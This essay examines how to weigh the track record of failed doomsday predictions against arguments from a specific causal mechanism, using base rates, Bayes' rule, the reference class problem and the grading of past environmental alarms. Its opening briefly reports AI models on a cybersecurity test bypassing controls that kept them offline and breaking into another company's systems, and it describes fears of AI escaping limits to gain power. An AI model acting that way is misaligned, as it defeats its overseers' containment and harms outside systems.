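# Weighing the record of failed doomsday predictions against arguments from a specific mechanism

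## The two kinds of evidence in the dispute

A doomsday prediction is a forecast that a coming event will destroy humanity or do it enormous harm. People have made such predictions for centuries, on both religious and scientific grounds, and most have been wrong. Anyone who hears a new one has two kinds of evidence to weigh: the record of similar predictions, and the mechanism, the chain of causes that would lead to the disaster. The two often support opposite conclusions. People have argued over which should count for more in disputes about nuclear war, overpopulation and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

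On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on social media that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, outlined the reasoning behind such fears, which is that AI models could escape their limits, rewrite themselves to gain power, and become too capable for humans to control. Coxon pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

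The political scientist John Mueller reacted quite differently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he set the warning beside older ones. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H.G. Wells wrote that the end of all life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller's point is that serious people have been making such predictions for a century and humanity has survived.

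### The arguments as premises

The record argument is the argument that a new warning is probably wrong because similar past warnings were wrong. The essay *Memetic Judo #1* gives a crude version of it: predictions of human extinction have never come true, so claims of such a risk are dubious. The essay's verdict is that this is a legitimate induction but a weak one. The weakness is easy to see, since the first correct prediction of extinction would have exactly the same record behind it. A stronger version claims less and adds a reason:

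1. Many people have predicted catastrophe, and nearly all the predictions that have come due have failed.
2. Many of the failed predictions came from able people, with arguments that well-informed contemporaries found convincing.
3. The new warning resembles the failed ones in the respects that made them fail.
4. Unless strong evidence sets a case apart, the success rate of similar cases is the best starting estimate for it.
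5. So the new warning is probably wrong.

Premise 2 matters more than it may seem. *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) likened warnings about AI to religious prophecy, and a reader who replied described a state of "epistemic learned helplessness". A person in this state has heard so many convincing arguments turn out wrong that another one hardly counts as evidence. The reader added that this state is often healthy.

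The mechanism argument is the argument that a catastrophe is likely because a stated chain of causes leads to it:

1. Certain conditions exist now or will exist soon.
2. A stated chain of causes leads from those conditions to catastrophe, and each link has evidence of its own.
3. Nothing is likely to break the chain in time.
4. Earlier predictions rested on other causes, so their failure does not test these links.
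5. So catastrophe is likely.

Defenders of a mechanism mostly dispute premise 3 of the record argument, the claim of resemblance. Another reader of Briggs's essay offered three cases in which a sceptic who trusted the record would have been wrong. In these cases, a physicist in 1942 warns that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor in January 2020 warns that a new disease could kill millions, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reports strangers in giant boats. The cases show that startling warnings sometimes come true, but not how often, because the reader picked them knowing how they ended. Briggs replied with a narrower class, claims that a god-like creature is coming and will bring either heaven on earth or ruin, and thought that such claims are rarely correct.

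Sceptics mostly attack the mechanism argument at premise 2, the evidence for the links. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* is a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts extinction from advanced AI. According to the critique, the book relies on parables and analogies, never states its premises clearly, and offers no theory that data could falsify. A sceptic can also accept the facts but deny that they belong to the chain. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the AI break-ins so far have generally been security incidents of a kind people have spent decades learning to fight. He would not predict the future, though, and granted that alignment, the problem of making an AI model's behaviour match what humans want, looks much harder than computer security.

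The two arguments also conflict directly at one point. Premise 4 of the mechanism argument, that the old failures do not test the new chain, is close to a flat denial of premise 3 of the record argument. Settling that disagreement requires looking at why the old predictions failed, since counting more failures will not resolve it.

### Base rates and the outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a new case is compared, and a base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky brought these ideas into the study of human judgement while thinking about late projects. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns outcomes in similar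 cases, such as how novels usually sell. They found that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and neglect distributional information.

Kahneman and Tversky's main illustration was planning. A building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays good. Each problem is unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 65%. A planner who thinks only about the details of the project tends to miss this and underestimate how long it will take. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and they recommended asking how long such projects usually take.

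Kahneman had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision making, and everyone on the team guessed that a draft would be finished in one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recalled in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the record of similar teams predicted this so closely, and he does not offer it as evidence for forecasting from similar cases; the experimental evidence is separate.

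The current names came a little later. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and forecast too optimistically because they take an "inside view", anchored on plans and scenarios. The inside view means forecasting a case from its own details and causes, while the outside view means forecasting it from the outcomes of similar cases. People have since stretched both terms (see the glossary entry *inside outside view*), so the narrow meanings are worth keeping.

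The outside view was meant to be combined with knowledge of the case. In Kahneman and Tversky's method, a forecaster starts with an intuitive estimate and moves it towards the class average, moving it further when such intuitions are less accurate. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the publisher correctly picks the better seller 80% of the time. That gives a rough accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect accuracy. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. With a score of 0, the publisher should ignore the intuitive estimate and forecast 4,000.

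Two things make it awkward to carry this over to catastrophes. Kahneman and Tversky themselves thought that some problems have little or no relevant distributional information, and gave as an example the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Yudkowsky makes much more of this gap. In a passage that *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes, he accepts that the outside view wins on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", but holds that it fails on "new things under the Sun", where people just end up arguing about which cases are similar. (Choosing a class is hard, but whether it is hopeless is another question.)

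The other difficulty is the direction of the error, since the planning fallacy makes people too hopeful about their own plans. A sceptic can treat a doomsday scenario as a kind of plan, with many steps that must all happen, and judge it less likely for that reason. But "we will fix the problem before it becomes dangerous" is much more literally a plan, so the lesson about late projects applies to it as well.

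### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting probability with new evidence. It is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19: one chance for, nineteen against. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is a claim's probability before counting a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the claim's probability after counting the evidence.

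Suppose a car's engine warning lamp comes on. Of every 20 cars that arrive at the local garage with the lamp lit, one has a serious fault, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The driver has also heard a knocking noise. Among cars with the lamp lit, 60% of those with a serious fault knock, compared with 6% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 60 / 6 = 10. The posterior odds are 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10 / 29, or about 34%. The lamp is still probably a false alarm, but a sensible driver would now put off a long trip.

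The lamp's history corresponds to the record, and the knock corresponds to the mechanism. If healthy cars knocked just as often as faulty ones, the ratio would be 1 and hearing a knock would not change the probability of a fault. Premise 2 of the record argument applies the same reasoning to warnings. If false warnings come with arguments as convincing as those for true warnings, then a convincing argument is very little evidence that a warning is true. A defender of the mechanism needs something that false warnings seldom have, such as a measurement that confirms one of the links in the mechanism.

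Kahneman and Tversky distinguished base rates from priors. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior is the probability a person holds before seeing the next piece of evidence. A base rate often makes a good prior, but one can also start with the mechanism and then take the record into account. Either order should give the same answer, as long as no evidence is counted twice.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

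Much of the dispute consists of people answering one question and drawing a conclusion about another. The three questions involved are how often catastrophes of a given kind happen, how often the people who predict them are right, and whether a particular argument is sound.

Forecasters can have a dreadful record even when the danger is real and regular. If a town floods once a century and a hundred residents each name a different year of the century for the flood, ninety-nine of them will be wrong, and the town will still flood. Similarly, the reader who raised the Aztec case imagined priests whose prophecies had failed every time, and the conquest still came. Mueller's list is evidence about forecasters, and inferring the frequency of the events from it requires a further step.

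Some forecasts are also harder to judge than others. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, so his forecast is easy to mark right or wrong. Hubinger gave a figure of over 10%, and someone who says 10% expects to survive. Mueller fairly complains that if nothing happens within the decade, such people can say they were 90% right. Bayes' rule shows how little a safe decade would count against them. Take someone who thinks at first that the risk is equally likely to have been 10% or practically nil. A safe decade is 0.9 times as probable on the first view as on the second, so it lowers the probability that the risk was real from 50% to about 47%. Hubinger could therefore accept that "the warning is probably wrong", if this means only that the disaster probably won't happen. The disagreement is over whether the risk is 10% or much smaller.

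An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who finds a faulty step in a proposed mechanism therefore has grounds to return to the probability they gave the conclusion before hearing the argument, which need not be zero.

### Extinction and survivable harm

Everything above also depends on what the warning predicts. Human extinction and a large disaster that most people survive are different events with different records. The prime minister in Mueller's list was wrong that the next war would end European civilisation, but that war did come and killed tens of millions of people. The warning was wrong as a forecast of extinction or collapse, but it looks rather good as a forecast of terrible harm.

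People in the dispute treat each of the two events as if it were the other. Marcus (2026) distinguishes them in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a reply to Coxon's warning. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but holds that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. A reader could accept all of that and still want strong action.

Every living observer will find a history with no human extinctions in it, however dangerous that history was, because nobody survives an extinction to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this survivorship effect to argue that failed prophecies should reassure us very little. A commenter objected on Bayesian grounds that once we have counted the past catastrophes, our existence is no further evidence of how frequent they are. The effect mostly goes away for survivable disasters, because people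 live to count them.

### The order of the weighing

Weighing a record against a mechanism takes these steps:

1. Choose the past predictions with which to compare the new one.
2. Grade each of them as true, false or undecided. This includes telling false alarms, where nothing would have happened even if nobody had acted, from averted disasters, where people acted and stopped a real danger. The year 2000 computer problem is a hard case of this.
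3. Turn the graded record into a starting probability.
4. Check the mechanism link by link, with the overpopulation forecasts (which failed) and the ozone warning (which held up) as models.
5. Settle how far to lean on the base rate, in the light of what forecasting research has found.
6. Combine the record and the mechanism, and decide whether the result justifies acting.
7. Put the current warnings about advanced AI through the same steps.

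## Choosing which past predictions to compare with

Before anyone can count failed predictions, they have to decide which predictions to count. In the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty by asking how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and also to the class of people with consumption, who died much younger. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, whose base rates can differ widely. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

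Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that we use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if enough cases have been recorded. If not, the rule may leave two broader classes with good data and no way to choose between them. The rule also needs a threshold for "reliable", and people can disagree about whether five cases are enough or fifty are needed.

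Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every informative interpretation of probability has this problem, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. Bayesians, for example, treat a probability as a degree of belief. If the only requirement is that a person's beliefs fit together, a Bayesian has no guidance about Smith. If beliefs must also fit the known frequencies, the Bayesian has to choose which frequencies. Hájek's own view is that probability is always relative to a condition, so Smith has one chance of survival given his age and another given his illness. He conceded that this leaves open which of them Smith's insurer should act on.

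An insurer has many customers, so it can check whether a way of classifying them gives accurate forecasts overall. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. A new doomsday warning is a single case, so we need other reasons for choosing which past predictions to compare it with.

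### The choices for a doomsday warning

In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the blogger taw (2009) put climate scientists' warnings into three classes and reached a different verdict for each, though the climate evidence was the same. As mainstream science, the warnings are very probably right. As "highly politicized science", they are far more likely to be completely wrong. As the work of "science-y Doomsday predictors", they are almost certainly wrong, because in taw's view no such prediction had ever come true.

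Anyone building a class of past warnings faces at least four such choices.

Whether to include religious predictions along with scientific warnings depends on a theory of where warnings come from. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844. The failure of that prediction is good evidence against his way of reading Daniel, but it seems to be no evidence about measurements of the atmosphere. A sceptic may think, however, that people are drawn to stories about the end of the world and look for support afterwards, in scripture or in computer models. If that is right, Miller's prediction belongs in the comparison.

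It also matters whether a lone author or a scientific body issued the warning. The failed predictions that taw named were Paul Ehrlich's about overpopulation and Matt Simmons's about an imminent decline in world oil production. A reader called toto objected that the news media had taken these men seriously, and asked when the scientific literature had ever reached a consensus on either claim. This objection is strong, because a class of warnings that people remember from the news will include many from bold individuals, and it is a poor guide to a warning that a scientific body has reviewed.

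The comparison class could also consist of warnings about extinction or about only regional harm. Past extinction warnings must have a success rate of zero, because nobody would be left to count one that came true (the survivorship effect). Warnings of famines, wars and epidemics have often come true, but these events are much more common than extinction. A reasonable compromise is to measure forecasters' accuracy on survivable disasters, then lower that figure for extinction because it is rarer.

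Finally, a class can be limited to predictions with a date, which are easy to grade. But authors who rashly name a year are probably wrong more often than careful ones, so their record will make a careful warning look worse than it should. Adding undated warnings doesn't help if the person counting treats every warning that hasn't come true yet as a failure.

The philosopher James Franklin has proposed a general test for such choices, which is to keep a feature only if the outcome varies with it. When someone values a house from the prices of similar houses, the number of bathrooms matters and the owner's eye colour does not. The feature "politicised" does badly on this test. Another reader of taw's post, Stuart Armstrong, pointed out that the examples were one-sided, since evolution, vaccines and genetically modified crops are also politicised. The mainstream science on these subjects has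 held up well. Opponents can also make a science political just by attacking it, which doesn't change the evidence.

### Wide and narrow classes

Suppose that a wide class contains 250 past warnings, of which 5 came true, a rate of 2%. Someone also finds 5 other warnings that resemble the new one much more closely, and 1 of these came true, a rate of 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

The wide class has more cases, so its rate is less uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%, while the interval for the narrow class runs from 0.5% to 72%. The narrow class has only five cases, so one success more or less shifts its rate by 20 percentage points. A wide class also requires fewer decisions about what to include, which leaves less room for bias. Its variety can help explain the failures too. If warnings based on scripture and warnings about oil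 and food all failed, the fault may lie in something common to doomsday warnings rather than in any of those subjects.

The advantage of the narrow class is relevance, since an average over unlike things may describe none of them. If 200 of the 250 warnings were religious and all of those failed, the 5 successes all came from the other 50. The success rate was then 0% for religious warnings and 10% for the rest, so the overall rate of 2% is wrong for both.

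Combining features can make a class more relevant. Bongo, a reader of taw's post, gave the example of meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless but most carnivorous predators are dangerous, so the two classes suggest different answers about the bear. Another reader, cousin_it, gave the usual advice to take the overlap of the classes. This works well for bears because people have met plenty of large meat-eating mammals, but there are too few doomsday warnings to do the same. The four choices above, each with two options, divide the 250 warnings into sixteen classes of about sixteen warnings each. Since only five warnings came true, at least eleven of the classes would have a rate of zero, whatever the real danger.

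### Borrowing from a larger class

A Bayesian can combine a narrow class with a larger one, which statisticians call "borrowing strength". In a hierarchical model, each narrow class has its own success rate, and these rates vary around the average of the larger class. The larger class supplies a prior for the narrow class's rate, and the cases in the narrow class then update that estimate.

The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It works roughly as if the forecaster had already seen *a* true warnings and *b* false ones, so its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *k* of the *n* real cases in the narrow class came true, the new estimate is:

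(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Beta(1, 49) has an average of 1/50, which matches the 2% rate of the wide class, and it counts for as much as 50 imaginary cases. With 1 true warning in 5, the estimate is (1 + 1) / (50 + 5) = 2/55, or 3.6%. Beta(0.1, 4.9) has the same average but counts for only 5 imaginary cases. The estimate is then (0.1 + 1) / (5 + 5) = 1.1/10, or 11%. The choice of prior matters less as the narrow class grows:

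| Prior | Imaginary cases | Estimate after 1 true in 5 | Estimate after 10 true in 50 | Estimate after 100 true in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 49) | 50 | 3.6% | 11% | 18% |
| Beta(0.1, 4.9) | 5 | 11% | 18% | 20% |

The strength of the borrowing depends on *a* + *b*, which should reflect how much success rates differ between kinds of warning. Beta(1, 49), with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, is appropriate if the rates for different kinds mostly lie within a few points of 2%. Beta(0.1, 4.9), with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, is appropriate if most kinds of warning are almost never right and a few are right fairly often.

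The 250 cases in the wide class give a fairly precise average, but they don't by themselves show how much one kind of warning differs from another, so their number alone is not a reason to set *a* + *b* to 250. To estimate that variation, a forecaster needs separate records for many kinds of warning. With only three or four kinds, the estimate is partly a judgement, and the forecaster should average over the possibilities. If the two priors seem equally plausible at first, and the forecaster then weights each by how well it predicted the 1 in 5, the combined estimate is about 6.4%.

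In this model, the sceptic and the defender of a mechanism disagree about the size of *a* + *b*. A sceptic who thinks that nearly all doomsday warnings fail for the same reason should choose a large value, and a defender who thinks that warnings based on measurements are different in kind should choose a small one. But both of their original estimates are hard to defend, because the sceptic's 2% assumes that kinds of warning do not differ at all, and the defender's 20% assumes that other warnings are no guide at all.

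### Reference class tennis

Comparing a warning with a narrower class of past predictions doesn't help if people choose the class for its result. Two people who disagree about the warning can each pick a class that supports the answer they already favour, and keep proposing new classes indefinitely. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky (2005) made this complaint before it had a name. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, part of a mailing-list discussion about when AI would arrive, he said that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be. The economist Robin Hanson still suggested taking predictions of events that the forecasters called unprecedented and counting how many of those events occurred. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who picks this class already has a good idea of what the count will show, and asked why not use predictions by people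 whose names end in N.

People who choose a comparison class after seeing the outcomes can often find one that supports their view. Suppose that warnings of every kind come true 2% of the time, and that someone sorts a hundred of them into twenty classes of five. The chance that at least one class contains a true warning is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. So a defender of a warning who searches the classes will usually find one with a rate of 20% or more, even though no kind of warning is more reliable than the others. A sceptic can find a class with a rate of zero even more easily, because about nine in ten classes contain no true warning.

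Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, added a second complaint, that people use the outside view to end an argument. In one experiment the post discusses, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Asking only about past work makes sense here because there are many past cases, and they are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. Yudkowsky argues that the method's success with homework doesn't justify choosing a class of old prophecies, citing their success rate of zero, and refusing to consider the details of a new technology.

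Yudkowsky suggests instead listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the new one. The label "a failed doomsday prediction" sounds relevant to almost any warning, while a description of the event itself, such as "a preacher misread the Book of Daniel in 1844", sounds much less relevant.

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He noted that simple linear models often beat expert intuition even though the world is not linear. He also argued that the cases need not be nearly identical, since a statistician can analyse any set of cases with any set of descriptions. Commenting on the 2010 post, he objected that he had debated the details of AI with Yudkowsky at length, and that calling a type of argument weak is not the same as ending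 the conversation.

Hanson (2008), in *Parsing the Parable*, granted that greater uncertainty makes an outside view less useful, because people disagree more about which cases to include. His most important reply was that someone who reasons from causes must also choose which few factors to model and what range of values to give them, and that uncertainty makes those choices harder too. This seems right, so the tennis objection gives people a reason to distrust classes chosen after the fact, but no reason to trust a mechanism built in the same way.

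Who is judging also matters. When Yudkowsky advised taw's readers to examine the thing itself, the commenter CronoDAS replied that this is often too difficult or too costly. A sixteen-year-old in a classroom cannot check how many protons a gold atom has, so has to judge which sources to trust. Most people who hear a warning about the climate or AI are in much the same position.

### What people mean by "outside view"

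In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) argues that people now use the term for too many different methods. The post's examples include extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds weird. Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The experiments supported using reference classes, but people wrongly treat the results as evidence for the other methods too.

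The term "outside view" is ambiguous, which matters a good deal for doomsday warnings because they nearly always sound weird. Someone who says "On the outside view, this is unlikely" might be summarising a count of 250 graded cases, or might mean only that the warning reminds them of science fiction or a cult. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

A critical reviewer of the post found this too absolute, arguing that people misuse many good concepts and that it is enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by the stronger version. Another reviewer kept the terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. For weighing a warning, the milder advice is enough, provided that people ask which class the speaker has in mind, how many cases it contains, and why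 it is a better choice than the other classes.

### Safeguards

The best protection is to fix the criteria before looking at the outcomes. As taw noted, the problem disappears when people agree on the classes in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects. This is harder with doomsday warnings because everyone in the dispute already knows how the famous cases ended. They can still write down the criteria, with a reason for each, and apply them to a source that neither side chose for its contents, such as every front-page warning of mass death in one newspaper over fifty years. Someone with no stake in the dispute can sort the warnings and include every one that meets the criteria, even those that are inconvenient for one side.

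The other protection is to report several classes, including those that gave unwelcome answers. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends this and suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class. In the invented example, an honest report would give the 2% and the 20%, along with the 3.6% and the 11% that come from combining them. Readers could then see how much the estimate depends on the strength of the borrowing. Agreement between classes is not independent confirmation, though, because classes overlap and the same failure, such as Ehrlich's, can be counted in several of them.

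A warning can also be split into parts, each compared with its own class of past predictions. This is more or less what taw did with climate change, judging the claim about the physical climate by the record of politicised science and the claim about human suffering by the record of doomsday predictors. The choice of classes is open to the criticisms above, but the split is a good idea. Armstrong observed that doomsday predictions tend to combine reasonable science with unwarranted conclusions. When they do, using a single success rate for the whole warning will underestimate how reliable the science is, and using the record of ordinary scientific findings will overestimate how reliable the conclusion is.

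## Grading past alarms as true, false or undecided

Once people have agreed on a class of past warnings, they still have to decide how each one turned out. Two studies that did this reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green (2011) examined 26 warnings of environmental catastrophe and found none of them accurate. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only 4 were. Some warnings are on both lists, so the choice of cases can't explain the whole difference, and much of it comes from the grading.

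### Six grades

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the next big storm and flood the town below. The dam might burst as predicted, or it might burst years later and flood only a few streets. Anyone can tell these outcomes apart if somebody kept a record of the engineer's original words.

Suppose the town reinforces the dam, and the storm passes without a flood. The warning was a false alarm if the old wall would have held, but the repair averted a disaster if the wall would have burst. Assuming the repair was good enough, the town was equally likely to stay dry in both cases, so the lack of a flood isn't evidence for either. To find out which happened, someone has to examine the old wall or check how an unreinforced dam of the same design did in a similar storm.

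Six grades cover the possibilities:

| Grade | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | The harm occurred at about the size and time stated | Independent records of the harm, and evidence that the stated cause produced it |
| Came true in part or late | The harm was smaller, narrower or later than the warning said | The same, plus the original wording |
| False alarm | The danger would not have materialised even if nobody had acted | A place where nobody acted and no harm followed, or later findings that break a link in the chain |
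| Averted disaster | The danger was real, and people stopped it | Signs of the danger before people acted, and evidence that they did enough, early enough, to stop it |
| Undecided | The deadline hasn't passed, or the evidence is missing or conflicting | An account of what finding would settle the matter |
| Too vague to grade | Nothing could count as success or failure, because the warning gives no definite harm, size or time | The original wording |

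A false alarm is especially hard to prove when the harm would take decades to appear. The International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence of safety before classifying a substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Hansen and Tickner note that it had put only one substance in that category by the time they wrote. A strict grader will therefore leave many slow hazards undecided for a long time rather than call them false, as an impatient grader would.

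The grade applies to the warning, not to the judgement of the people who gave it. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it doesn't have this effect in humans. The alarm was false, but as Hansen and Tickner say, nobody in 1977 could have known that the cause of the rats' cancer was irrelevant to people.

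### Green and Armstrong's 26 analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, forecasting researchers who reject the predictions of dangerous global warming, used a method called structured analogies. It is a formal version of the outside view in which the forecaster codes the outcome of each past case as a number.

Green and Armstrong searched the literature, asked experts and put out public appeals, which gave them 71 proposed analogies to the alarm over global warming. They kept the 26 that met three criteria:

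1. The alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe arising from the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
2. Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
3. It came with calls for strong action.

Green and Armstrong coded each case separately. They scored a forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if there was little or no effect, and −1 if the effect went in the opposite direction. None of the 26 forecasts scored +1. Governments had intervened in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong judged that the intervention did harm in 20 of them and was effective in none. They concluded that the warming alarm was the latest example of a common social phenomenon.

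*Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) gave a committee of the US Congress the full list of past alarms. It includes Thomas Malthus's 1798 prediction of famine, the fear of a timber shortage in 1865, the eugenicists' fear of human degeneration, and the global cooling scare of the 1970s. These are fair examples of failure, but the list also includes brain and organ damage from leaded petrol, lung disease from asbestos, the health effects of second-hand smoke, and damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Asbestos does cause lung disease and lead does damage the brain, so a grading method that puts these warnings on a par with eugenics is badly flawed.

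Green and Armstrong could reply that they were grading forecasts of catastrophe, and that some real harms were smaller than forecast. This is hard to check because, at the time of the testimony, they had published descriptions of only nine cases. For the rest, readers cannot see which forecast they graded.

Green and Armstrong's scale also has no grade for an averted disaster. Governments intervened in 23 of the 26 cases, and in each of those the catastrophe may have failed to occur because the danger was never real or because the intervention worked. Green and Armstrong rule out the second explanation by judging that no intervention was effective. Their finding of zero accurate forecasts therefore depends on 23 judgements about policy, each at least as hard to make as the judgement about the forecast.

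The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but disputed the grades in the two cases he knew something about. One was the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Green and Armstrong scored −1. Gelman had the impression that experts think wiring has no effect on cancer, so the score should be 0. The difference doesn't change the overall result, since both scores count as inaccurate.

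The more important case is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, which Gelman had worked on in the 1990s. Green and Armstrong scored this warning −1 too, which would mean that radon at home saves lives. Gelman replied that only a minority believe this, and that radon is usually thought to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A reader called Phil proposed a score of +1, because the best studies find more lung cancer at around the radon level where the government advises people to act. Gelman also disputed the grade of "harmful" for the government's policy, which was mainly to advise people to test their homes and fix those with too much radon. Whether the policy was worth the money is debatable, but he thought most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost.

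Gelman worried more generally that some past alarms may not be relevant to climate change. Radon and power lines can harm only a limited number of people, while the fears about climate change include the flooding of whole regions. He was still willing to learn about large risks from small ones, as long as the model explicitly included the extrapolation.

To their credit, Armstrong and colleagues called their findings preliminary and invited others to recode the cases. But the manuscript stayed unpublished, and the work was still an "ongoing study" when The Washington Times (2013) printed the result two years later.

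### Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases

The other study arose from a dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious suspected danger without waiting for proof. Critics say this leads to a great deal of needless regulation. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) gathered the critics' examples to see how many of the regulations had really been needless. The European Environment Agency published Hansen and Tickner's fuller account in 2013.

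They looked for what they call regulatory false positives. A case has to meet two conditions:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk.

"High confidence" comes from a scale used for climate science, on which it means a probability of 67% to 95%. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as measures, but a decision to do more research does not.

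Hansen and Tickner found their 88 cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. Four publications supplied most of the cases. To grade each case, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews if there were no international ones, and then journal articles. When expert panels disagreed, they usually didn't call the case a false positive.

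Counting the entries in their full list gives the following totals. The last column translates their categories into the six grades above.

| Category | Cases | Example | Grade on the six-grade scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer | Undecided |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Came true, came true in part, or averted disaster |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer | Could be any grade |
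| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Depends on which harm is meant |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Could be any grade |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin | False alarm |

"Too narrow a definition of risk" means a critic disproved or played down one harm and ignored another. For example, critics who say nuclear plants are safe for their neighbours have not addressed radioactive waste.

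A risk-risk trade-off is a case where reducing one danger would increase another. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 US regulators reduced the permitted level and required an additive that blocks that reaction, and producers eventually cut the residual nitrite to about a fifth of its earlier level. A warning in this category could still be true or false, because the category describes a problem with the remedy.

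The four false positives are saccharin, the 1976 swine flu programme, which prepared for an epidemic that never came, the long American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and the US Department of Agriculture's 1971 decision on extra planting. The department expected southern corn leaf blight to return and ruin much of the harvest. The blight did return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. On the six-grade scheme this warning came true in part, so not all the agreed false positives are clear cases.

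Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the project an excellent idea but argued that its criteria label highly uncertain risks as "real". Cox said the grounds for this label included the lack of a known safe dose, the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil, regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits treated as true values, and statistical associations treated as proven causes. Cox argued that such criteria can label even a nonexistent risk as "real", which might explain why the study found so few false positives.

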